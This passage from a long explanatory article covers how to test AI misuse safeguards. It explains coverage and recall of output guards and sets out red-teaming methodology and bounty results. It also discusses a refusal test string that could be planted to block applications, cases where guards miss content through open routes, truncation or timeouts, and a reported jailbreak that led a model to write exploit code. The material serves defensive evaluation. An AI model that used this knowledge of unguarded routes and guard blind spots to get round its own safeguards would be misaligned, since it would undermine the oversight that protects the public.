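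A tester who sees which layer acted knows that the output guard blocked 12 answers, but not how many of the 8 delivered answers it received. If it received all 8, its recall is 12/20, or 60%. If it received none, its recall is 12/12, or 100%. In either case, coverage times recall is 60%, so the tester knows exactly how much the guard contributed, but not whether the shortfall came from the classifier or the route. The logs record that the guard received 15 answers, so it missed 3 of the delivered answers and never received the other 5.

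The logs do not remove the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. For a proportion p measured on n items, a common 95% interval is Wilson's:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 12 out of 15, this gives a plausible range of about 55% to 93% for the guard's recall on further answers of the same kind. With 300 received answers and the same 80% recall, the range would be 75% to 84%. But only 15 of the 1,000 requests produced an answer that the guard received, so getting 300 would take about 20,000 requests, and the operator might well block the account before then.

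The logs also help the developer choose a fix.

| Change | Leaks prevented | Leaks left |
|---|---|---|
| Make the classifier perfect | 3 | 5 |
| Put the output guard on the open route | About 4 | About 4 |
| Do both | 8 | 0 |

A perfect classifier would catch the 3 answers that the guard missed, but the other 5 would still leak through the open route. If the developer closed the route instead, the guard would receive those 5 answers and, at 80% recall, block about 4 of them, assuming they are about as hard to recognise as the other 15. The two options are closer than these figures suggest, because recall is uncertain and closing the route might prevent anywhere from about 3 leaks to nearly 5. However, no developer can make a classifier perfect, and a more realistic improvement, from 80% to 90% recall, would prevent only one or two leaks.

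Coverage also depends on which routes the tester used. It would have been 0% if all 20 harmful answers had left by the open route, and 100% if none had. Reporting coverage separately for each route is therefore more useful. An average is particularly misleading about determined attackers, who will keep using an open route once they find it.

### Testing a masked guard

An operator can test a masked output guard by giving it harmful answers directly, instead of waiting for one to get past the earlier layers. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5. Participants on the red-teaming platform Gray Swan submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted the reports into six kinds of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that its output monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were not really violations.

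That is a good result for the monitor. But if the monitor responds the same way to every jailbreak of a given kind, the 60 examples amount to only six independent observations, which are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

The result also measures recall, not coverage, because a test like this runs the monitor on a captured answer and so assumes that the monitor would have received it. It can't reveal a route on which the monitor doesn't run, or a fault that cuts an answer short before it reaches the monitor. In the invented example, giving the guard all 20 harmful answers directly would have led to about 16 blocks, even though the live system blocked only 12.

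### Content that a guard skips by design

Some systems deliberately keep content from a guard, usually to save computing time or reduce false alarms. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested such a system in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, using Jev to guard a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev is a general-purpose model that answers a developer's question with a probability, in this case the probability that a text is harmful.

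In their tiered version, Jev scored each prompt, and the system blocked those that scored 0.9 or more. If a prompt scored below 0.3, the model's answer went to the user unchecked. For prompts in between, Jev also scored the answer, and the system blocked it if that score was 0.5 or more. The following results are calculated from their published counts for the 720 prompts labelled harmful.

| Outcome | Prompts |
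|---|---|
| Jev blocks the prompt | 661 |
| The model refuses | 12 |
| The model answers, and Jev reviews and blocks the answer | 7 |
| The model answers, and Jev reviews and releases the answer | 29 |
| The model answers, and Jev never reviews the answer | 11 |

The model gave 47 answers, of which Jev reviewed 36. If all the answers were harmful, coverage would be 77%, almost the same as in the invented example. But Jev blocked only 7 of those 36. If it had also reviewed the other 11 and blocked the same proportion, it would have stopped about 2 more. Classifying the 36 more accurately could have stopped up to 29 more, so the classifier looks like a bigger problem here than the gap in coverage.

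Many of those 29 answers may have been harmless. The labels describe the prompts, and nobody independently judged all the answers. One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 answers that the unguarded model had given to prompts labelled harmful, and found 6 of them safe. The share of safe answers may well be higher among the 29, because Jev was less sure that their prompts were harmful. If the 7 blocked answers were all harmful, Jev's recall on the answers it reviewed could be anywhere from 19%, if all 29 were harmful too, to 100%, if none were.

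Some of the 29 may also belong under incomplete content, because Jev received each answer without the prompt. One prompt labelled unsafe scored 0.78, but its answer scored 0.01. The answer may have been harmless, or it may only have looked harmless without the prompt. The missing context could also produce false alarms. A prompt asking how to stage a massacre for a TV show scored 0.41, but the answer scored 0.64 and the system blocked it, possibly because the answer alone did not make the fictional purpose clear.

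Reviewing every answer would probably have blocked more harmless ones. Of the 214 answers that skipped review, 203 were responses to harmless prompts. In the middle tier, Jev wrongly blocked 6 of 43 answers to harmless prompts. At that rate, reviewing everything would have added about 28 false alarms along with those 2 extra catches. Both figures are probably too high, since prompts with low scores should produce milder answers. The researchers could check the figures because they had Jev score every answer in advance and reconstructed the different systems from the stored scores.

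Having the output check review more answers did not always make the system safer. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari searched for better thresholds, the best ones cut the number of answers to prompts labelled harmful from 40 to 27 without increasing refusals of harmless prompts. With these thresholds, Jev reviewed only 28 answers instead of 79, because the system blocked more prompts at the start and released more answers unchecked. The researchers chose these thresholds on the same prompts they reported results for. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the selected tiered setting had no output review. A gap in coverage is therefore worth investigating, but filling it is not always the best response.

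Any cascade creates this kind of gap, because the second stage never receives content that the first stage doesn't flag. When ChatGPT Agent launched, a fast classifier screened for biology-related content, and a reasoning model examined only what the classifier flagged. OpenAI says the protections cover 100% of the Agent's traffic, but only the fast classifier examined all of it. The classifier's recall on biology-related content was 96.0%, so about 4% of that content never reached the reasoning model.

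The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8%. This figure and the fast classifier's come from different tests, so their product, 80%, may not be the share of dangerous content that the cascade caught. OpenAI measured the fast classifier on content that resembled ordinary traffic, and the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples, some of which an earlier version had missed. Dangerous content might be easier to recognise as biology than an average passing mention of the subject, or harder if someone had disguised it. To measure the cascade's recall, OpenAI would have to send the same harmful items through both stages.

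OpenAI also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each stage, separately from recall. This is presumably how often the classifier returned a verdict when the system called it. If so, it rules out leaks caused by the classifier failing to run when called, but it doesn't cover routes that never call the classifier.

### What a tester can check from outside

An authorised tester without logs can't directly observe whether a guard received the content, but can send something harmless that should set off the guard and see which routes trigger it.

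Antivirus companies have long had a standard item for this purpose. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing a scanner with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR, a European antivirus research body, instead offers a harmless file of 68 characters that most scanners agree to treat as a virus. Its designers wanted a text short and simple enough for a helpdesk worker to read out over the telephone, according to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016). (AMTSO is the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization.)

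If the scanner reacts to the file, it is installed and running. AMTSO stresses that this does not prove the scanner is properly configured or can detect any real virus. Scanners recognise the file by its exact characters but detect most modern malware by other means.

If the scanner doesn't react, the result is harder to interpret. Abrams (1999) lists four possible reasons, including bad installation, which is the fault the file is meant to reveal. The scanner may also not support the test, or the characters may not have been at the very start of the file.

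The EICAR test file is most useful for testing coverage. EICAR also supplies it inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within another archive, so that users can see how many layers their scanner checks. AMTSO's web page *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* delivers the file as a download that starts without the user asking for it. The file and the expected reaction are the same as in any other EICAR test, so a failure suggests that the scanner doesn't cover that delivery route.

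Anthropic published something similar for Claude in 2025. Its guide to streaming refusals gave developers a long, meaningless string that made the API return a refusal. The stated purpose was to let them test whether their applications handled refusals correctly. A refusal therefore proved that something on the route recognised the string and that the signal reached the application, but a simple text match could have produced the same response without a classifier judging anything.

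Tests with the string also showed that an item can easily fail to arrive as the tester sent it. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger aphyr put the string on web pages and asked Claude to read them. Claude seemed to ignore it in ordinary paragraphs and reacted only when the page marked it as code. Claude also often read a stored copy of the page instead of fetching the current one. A tester who tried a single ordinary paragraph might have concluded that no guard covered web pages, and after correcting the page might have kept testing the old version.

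Anthropic has since withdrawn the string. Neither *Streaming refusals*, an earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, nor the current page lists it, and Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* reports that it no longer worked as of May 2026. Frichette had described how anyone who could place the string in text that an application reads, such as a support ticket, could stop the application from working. Anthropic presumably withdrew it because of that risk. A string that worked only from a registered test account would avoid most of the problem.

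Public test items can also weaken the guards they test. The antivirus industry had to tighten the definition of the EICAR file in 2003, after a worm appeared that began with the same characters and many scanners misidentified it as the harmless test file.

Without a working string, the tester can use a benign item that the guard is known to block. The tester sends it several times through each product and interface: the app, the API, batch processing, and any cloud service that resells the model. Unlike an anchor item, this item should score far above the threshold, so that the guard blocks it every time and even a single pass is informative. The tester should also keep the account, model version and surrounding instructions the same wherever possible.

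Suppose the guard blocks the item ten times out of ten in the app and never in ten attempts through the batch service. Chance can't explain that difference. The batch service may lack the guard, run it with a different policy or threshold, or have it in shadow deployment. The tester's script may also have failed to detect the blocks, since the refusal signal on Claude differs between products.

If the guard blocks the item, this is better evidence than a reaction to a test string, because the classifier probably had to judge the content. The block shows that the guard received this item on this route and that the system acted on the verdict. The result can go out of date quickly. For example, the school biology questions that Fable 5 blocked in June 2026 probably stopped being useful test items after the August retraining.

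None of these checks proves that a guard receives real harmful content, partly because harmful content often appears in a different place from the test item. In the 1,000-request example, a benign item in the request could set off the input guard on both routes. The tester would then conclude that both routes were protected, although one had no output guard. To check the output guard, the tester needs a harmless request that passes the input guard and leads to a harmless answer that the output guard is known to block. Such items are much harder to find, and with an exchange classifier the tester may not be able to separate the two.

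The other reason is that the route may depend on the content itself. In the Jev system, a harmless prompt that scores 0.5 triggers a review of the answer, while a harmful one that scores 0.2 does not. A tester could send the harmless prompt a thousand times and see the review block the answer every time without learning that the answer to the harmful prompt would go out unchecked.

### Reporting a gap

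A tester who finds a route that seems to lack a guard should tell the developer privately, because anyone who learns of the gap can use it until the developer closes it. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI set up a bug bounty for selected researchers and formed a team to handle reported weaknesses. The team may try to reproduce the problem and confirm that OpenAI's systems missed the attack. It may then patch the automated systems, update the policy and the evaluations, or find that the model needs retraining.

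The tester usually can't tell which of these fixes the problem needs, so the report should describe what happened without diagnosing the cause. For example, it can say that the app blocked this item ten times out of ten and the batch service never blocked it. Saying that the classifier fails on batch requests would be a guess, and it could lead the developer to retrain a classifier that never ran. If the report includes the exact item, the route, the time of each attempt and the raw responses, the developer can look up the requests in its logs and see whether the guard received them.

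## Red-teaming for failures that a fixed test set misses

A fixed test set measures how a guard handles items written before the test began. When a guard blocks someone who wants harmful content, that person will use the result to decide what to try next. In red-teaming, testers do the same with the developer's permission.

Adaptive testers can find failures that even a very large fixed test misses. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models with software that recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several hundred thousand prompts found no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help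 with cyberattacks. FAR.AI warns that skilled attackers who learn from each result can probably find far more than its software did. For some models in its test, such expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Fixed tests also lose value as developers work with them. Cunningham and colleagues found automated tests useful for quickly improving Constitutional Classifiers++, but warn that a developer who relies on them alone may fit the guard to a limited set of cases. They also recommend regular human red-teaming.

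Red-teaming results depend on who the testers are, how long they work and what they get paid for, so if they find no serious failure, that may be because the team is weak rather than because the guard is strong.

### What to settle before testing starts

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse. AISI asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. It recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence.

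Red-teaming starts with a claim to test. AISI suggests turning usage rules into requirements. For example, a ban on malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. Read literally, that requirement fails if anyone succeeds even once, so AISI advises developers to add which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. A testable version might be that someone without specialist training, using one ordinary account for up to 40 hours, cannot get usable answers to more than two of eight specified questions. An expert who succeeds in ten hours has not refuted this claim, but a novice who succeeds by copying the expert's method might.

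The testers' access should match the claim too. AISI distinguishes between safeguards that keep attackers from gaining access to a system and safeguards that stop attackers with access from getting harmful output. If the developer agrees never to suspend the testers' accounts, the testers can make thousands of attempts that a real attacker might not get to make, and the test does not cover account bans.

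Testers also need a definition of success, and the published ones differ. In Anthropic's test, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. FAR.AI calls a method universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A method that works on six of eight questions would be a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's test but would not be universal by FAR.AI's definition, because six is exactly three-quarters of eight.

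To grade the red-teamers' results, Cunningham and colleagues first collected answers from a model without safeguards. Language models turned these into a checklist for each question and graded the results against it. An answer passed if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer. This is a reasonable way to grade thousands of answers, but a checklist can give background facts as much credit as the one step that matters. An answer with 60% of the points could therefore be useless and one with 40% dangerous, so experts should probably read every answer near the cut-off.

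Graders who have seen the response can also misjudge the request, because a harmless response makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI deals with this. Graders rate the request before they see the response, then rate the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. The two ratings together determine severity. For example, if the model writes a working vulnerability scanner, Scale AI treats this as a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, but rating the request and response separately seems sensible whoever does the grading.

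Finally, testers need to decide when to stop. If a method has a 1% chance of success per attempt, and testers stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of attempts, the reported rate will average 4.7%, because lucky early successes pull it up. A developer who can end the test at any time is tempted to do the opposite and stop before any attempt succeeds. Fixing the number of hours or attempts in advance avoids both problems.

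### Four ways to measure robustness

| Measure | What it estimates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | How often a given set of attacks works | The choice of attacks |
| Expert hours to a first serious failure | How long a skilled person needs | The tester, luck and what others have published |
| Serious failures per thousand attempts | How often a whole campaign finds something | What counts as an attempt |
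| Breadth of a failure | How much one method unlocks | The list of target tasks |

Success rates are the easiest red-teaming results to compare across many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. In November 2026, the rate for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker making 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. However, the same 1.4% could come from a few attacks that always work and many that never do, in which case repeating a failed attack would achieve nothing. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker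 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so the single-attempt rate probably understates what a persistent attacker can do.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a closer measure of the effort an attacker needs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on the second.

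The figure is easy to overinterpret. AISI measured whether the systems complied with harmful requests, which does not show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them. The comparison covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress in other areas and on some other systems. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, including the stronger one in this comparison.

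A single discovery time also depends heavily on luck. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the discovery times for two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more (7 hours against 10 minutes) in about 5% of comparisons. How the systems failed is therefore better evidence than the ratio. The first fell to an attack that was already public, whereas the second required a new one. But expert hours measure how hard an attack is to discover, and once someone publishes the new one, the next attacker may need only minutes.

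FAR.AI measures the effort of jailbreaking a model in dollars. It estimates that an attacker using its software would spend $58 to develop a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that works in every domain FAR.AI tested, or $24 to develop one for cyberattacks. It puts the cost above $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates make models easy to compare, but they apply only to attackers who have FAR.AI's software.

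A method's breadth, meaning how many kinds of harmful request it works on, matters because serious harm usually requires several kinds of help. If a method works on only one question, the attacker has to find another for the next. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead measures breadth across models, and gives a method more points for working on models from several companies than on several models from the same company. That is useful for judging the danger to the public, but someone assessing a single guard needs to know how many kinds of harmful request get past it.

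### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

Red-teamers tested four successive versions of Anthropic's weapons guard through a bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues used serious failures per thousand attempts as their main measure, because their campaigns differed greatly in size. The intervals below treat each finding as an independent chance event.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts | 95% interval |
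|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The campaign against the final version took an estimated 1,736 hours and offered a bounty of up to $35,000. Nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. That is a good result in itself, but it is much weaker evidence that the final version is more robust than the two-stage one. If the two were equally robust, the final version would have had no more than one of the six findings about half the time. Even compared with the oldest version, which had 13 findings, a result this favourable would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

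These calculations are too generous because red-teamers reuse the weaknesses they discover, so one discovery can lead to several findings. A thousand small variations on a failed idea also count as a thousand attempts but reveal little more than the first. A team could therefore halve the failure rate by doubling the number of attempts with prompts that won't work. The final campaign averaged 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that many were quick variations or came from scripts.

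The count of attempts also depends on the guard's refusals. Anthropic counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but it could also exclude a red-teamer who got past the guard nearly every time.

Discovery times, which are self-reported, don't show the same pattern as the failure rates. The one high-risk finding against the final version took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum discovery time of any version. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the guards are equally strong. The average for the two-stage version was 33 hours, slightly longer than the final version's 30.

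The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading checklists, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks while lowering them for narrower ones. The sample questions probably made participants more effective, while the lower rewards may have discouraged them from submitting narrower jailbreaks. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign to Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change in model matters little for the first two versions because the classifiers largely determine robustness.

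No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had therefore shown only that its participants, with their skills and rewards, had not found one. The same limit applies to the clean result for the final version.

### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way for a developer to decide how many hours of expert effort are enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller, testable ones. AISI wrote this example with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. In it, a hypothetical developer claims that its model, with safeguards, does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold.

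According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer first has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the red-teamers may test parts separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the estimate into an uplift model, along with evidence about what the AI system can do and assumptions about who might want to misuse it. The model calculates how far the extra effort would deter real misuse and produces a risk estimate that the developer can compare with the threshold.

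How much misuse is prevented by making an attack take longer depends on how many attackers would persist. As an invented example, suppose that 400 people a year would spend at least 10 minutes trying to misuse a system. If only 25 of them would persist for 7 hours, raising the required effort from 10 minutes to 7 hours cuts the number who get through by a factor of 16. If 250 would persist, it cuts the number by less than half. Red-teaming can measure the required effort, but it can't show how many real attackers would give up.

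Results from separate parts are also hard to combine. If the input guard takes 3 hours to beat and the output guard takes 4, beating the whole system may not take 7. It could take less time if a trick that beats one guard also beats the other, or more if the methods for beating each guard interfere with each other. Separate tests avoid masking, but the developer still needs at least some attempts against the complete system.

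The safety case also covers what happens after release, when people will discover new methods and more people will try. The developer keeps estimating the risk, for example through a bounty programme, and changes the safeguards or the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The example allows one month for this, which the paper calls an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer conservatively expects to need.

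### The suspension of Fable 5

This happened with Fable 5 within days of its release on June 9, 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting the model that got past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

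Anthropic argued that the method had given people nothing new. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

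Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms that the new classifier causes in routine coding. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell how precisely the classifier recognises the technique, because a classifier that blocked every request to look for a software bug would also stop the technique in over 99% of cases.

Outside views of the incident are less informative than they appear. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong", but the wording is Anthropic's and no results are given. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledges knowing very little about the specifics. AI Frontiers calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". The most useful independent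 evidence is FAR.AI's July test, in which Fable 5 withstood every attack, but FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's account of a narrow one.

The dispute would have been easier to settle if Anthropic had published a detailed claim before the launch. In July, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to stop. They should block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. They may allow searches for easier ones, although the safety margin still blocks many of these. By that standard, most of what Amazon found was not a serious failure. But under the same list, the classifiers should also block exploit development, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. So even if the one demonstration in Amazon's report helped nobody, it looks like a failure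 of the safeguards under Anthropic's own policy.

### Why one blocked technique is weak evidence about the next

The 99% figure mainly shows that the training worked, and an attacker who finds the technique blocked will try something else. It is hard to know how many other techniques remain, but the pattern of reports gives a clue. Suppose a bounty programme receives 20 valid reports after a fix, and 8 of them use a method that appears in no other report. The Good–Turing formula, a standard way to estimate how much remains undiscovered, divides the number of methods seen exactly once by the number of reports. The result is a 40% chance that the next report will use a new method. If most reports repeated a few known methods, the estimate would be much lower and fixing those methods would achieve more. The formula assumes that the reporters work independently. With only one report, like Amazon's,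 it gives 100%, which means only that a single report is no evidence that the list of methods is complete.

Even the known technique may not be fully blocked. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts would help an attacker little, but that claim needs to be tested separately.

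A better way to test a retrained guard is to leave whole families of attacks out of its training data and measure its recall on them. The developer can also give the new version to red-teamers who don't know what has changed. Sending the old and new versions the same harmless requests would show whether the new one just blocks more of everything. Anthropic has promised to share with the US government, for independent testing, the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. It has also opened a programme for security researchers to report suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

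### Rating how serious a failure is

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It argued that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
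- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, such as when a narrow method exposes one devastating flaw, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores. The Amazon technique would presumably be at level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

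The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today would provide no capability gain, since every scanner detects it.

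That makes sense for setting priorities, but a level 0 rating does not mean the guard worked. A classifier may miss a request that its policy clearly prohibits and cause no extra harm because the answer is available elsewhere. A tester should therefore record the miss separately from its severity. Otherwise the developer may ignore a weakness that becomes dangerous when a more capable model runs behind the same guard.

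The moving baseline also makes one company's rating depend on other companies' safeguards. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a very similar scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if an attacker could get equally good results elsewhere, including from a model with fewer safeguards. If one capable model is easy to break, jailbreaks of better-guarded models with similar abilities will therefore look less serious. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

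## Testing with logs

In the 1,000-request example, a tester who saw only stops and deliveries could not tell whether the output guard's recall was 0% or 100%. A tester with the logs could calculate that it was 80%, but only because the logs covered every answer the guard received, including those it let through. When an operator logs only flags, a harmful answer leaves no entry if the guard missed it or never received it.

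According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will give Apollo Research, an outside assessor and one of the four firms, records of flagged behaviours and interventions. Those records cover only what OpenAI's monitors caught, so Apollo will have to use its access to the models to look for what the monitors missed.

### What to record

To separate the possible causes of a leak, the log needs these fields for every check, whatever the verdict:

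| Field | What stays undecided without it |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | Which guard record belongs to which answer |
| Route | Whether a gap affects one product or all of them |
| Guard version | Whether a later retest concerns the same classifier and policy |
| Text the guard received, or a hash of it | Whether a low score was a miss or the content arrived incomplete |
| Score | Whether the guard came close to flagging the answer |
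| Threshold | Whether that score should have led to a flag |
| Verdict | Whether the software compared the score with the threshold correctly |
| Action taken | Whether the system acted on a flag |
| Timeout or error | Whether the check finished |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and two different texts almost never share one. An operator who doesn't want to store conversations can store hashes instead. The tester then hashes the answer they received, and a match shows that the guard received exactly that text. A mismatch is less informative, because one extra space changes the whole hash, so logging the length as well helps. With an exchange classifier, the operator has to hash the answer separately from the rest of the conversation, or the tester's hash will never match.

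A streaming guard's log should record how far the last completed check reached, and when, because the user may already have read text the guard had not yet checked.

### Diagnosing one harmful answer

Suppose a tester receives a harmful answer and looks up its request identifier in the log. These questions, in this order, narrow down the cause:

1. Does the log contain an output-guard record for this request? If not, the guard did not run or the logging failed.
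2. Did the check finish? If it timed out, the system delivered the answer without a verdict.
3. Did the guard receive the whole answer? If not, its score is weak evidence about the classifier.
4. Was the score below the threshold? If so, the guard missed the answer.
5. If the score was above the threshold, what did the system do? If it delivered the answer anyway, the fault lies in enforcement.

Five invented records show how this works. Each answer is 4,800 characters long, and the threshold is 0.5.

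| Answer | Characters the guard received | Score | Action | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No record | No record | No record | Guard did not run, or logging failed |
| B | 4,800 | None, timeout | Deliver | Check did not finish |
| C | 1,200 | 0.04 | Deliver | Incomplete content |
| D | 4,800 | 0.31 | Deliver | Miss |
| E | 4,800 | 0.93 | Deliver | Enforcement failure |

From outside, all five cases look the same. If the log lacked the text the classifier received and its length, C would look like D, and the developer might retrain a classifier that had received only a quarter of the answer. If the log lacked the threshold, the tester could not be sure about D, because a score of 0.31 would count as a flag on a system that blocks at 0.2.

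The operator may not consider answer B a fault. Some operators decide in advance to deliver an answer if a check takes too long, so that a slow check doesn't take the whole service down. The classifier still isn't the cause, and the remedy is to allow more time or to hold the answer until the check finishes.

The diagnosis for E assumes that the guard was supposed to act. A guard in shadow deployment would leave the same record, so the action field should include the guard's mode. If the log gave the action as "stop" but the tester still saw the answer, either the stop came too late or other software did not act on it.

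A cascade needs a record for each stage. If the first stage gave an answer a low score, it is normal to have no second-stage record.

### When there is no record

Answer A remains unresolved. An operator can investigate it with planted requests, which are harmless items that the guard reliably blocks. The tester notes the identifier of each planted request and later looks for it in the log.

| Planted request | Record found | No record found |
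|---|---|---|
| System blocks it | Guard and logging both work | Logging failed |
| System delivers it | Guard ran, but it scored the item too low or the system did not act | Guard probably did not run |

The last cell says "probably" because one crash could stop both the system from acting and the log from recording.

With enough planted requests, the operator can estimate how often each fault occurs. In a hypothetical test, the operator sends 1,000 planted requests through the batch service. The system blocks 920 and delivers 80. Records exist for 911 of the blocked requests and none of the delivered ones. Logging therefore lost 9 of 920 records, or about 1%, and the guard apparently failed to run on the 80 delivered requests. If 8.9% of real batch requests also lack a record, the guard probably never checked about nine-tenths of those requests.

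Planted requests should go out at both busy and quiet times, since timeouts are more common under heavy load. The operator has to exclude these requests from its traffic statistics and from any count that could lead to a ban. A list of identifiers is the best way to do this, because a visible label might change how the system treats the request.

This method doesn't work for a guard in shadow deployment, which never blocks anything, so a planted request without a record fits either explanation. The operator needs a separate count, such as the number of calls the guard's own server handled.

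### Replay

Replay means running stored traffic through a guard again. It can show why the guard missed answer C. The tester runs the guard version that was live at the time on the first 1,200 characters of the answer, then on the whole answer. If the fragment scores 0.04 and the whole answer 0.9, the classifier would have caught the answer had it received all of it. If both score low, the developer has to fix both the truncation and the classifier.

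Developers can also use replay to compare two versions of a guard on the same month of real traffic. Reviewers then only need to read the exchanges where the versions disagree.

However, when the old guard blocked a request at the input, the model wrote no answer, so there is nothing to replay through a new output guard. If the new input guard is more permissive, the output guard will have to check answers that the logs don't contain. Testing a linear probe also requires activations, not just text. An operator who didn't store them has to run every exchange through the same version of the language model again.

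Replay is also impossible if the operator has deleted the content. *CSAM Detection*, from the moderation software company Hive, describes a classifier for child sexual abuse images. Hive converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, then permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. This keeps illegal images out of storage, but nobody can later run the same image through a classifier that needs the picture.

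### Shadow deployment and flag rates

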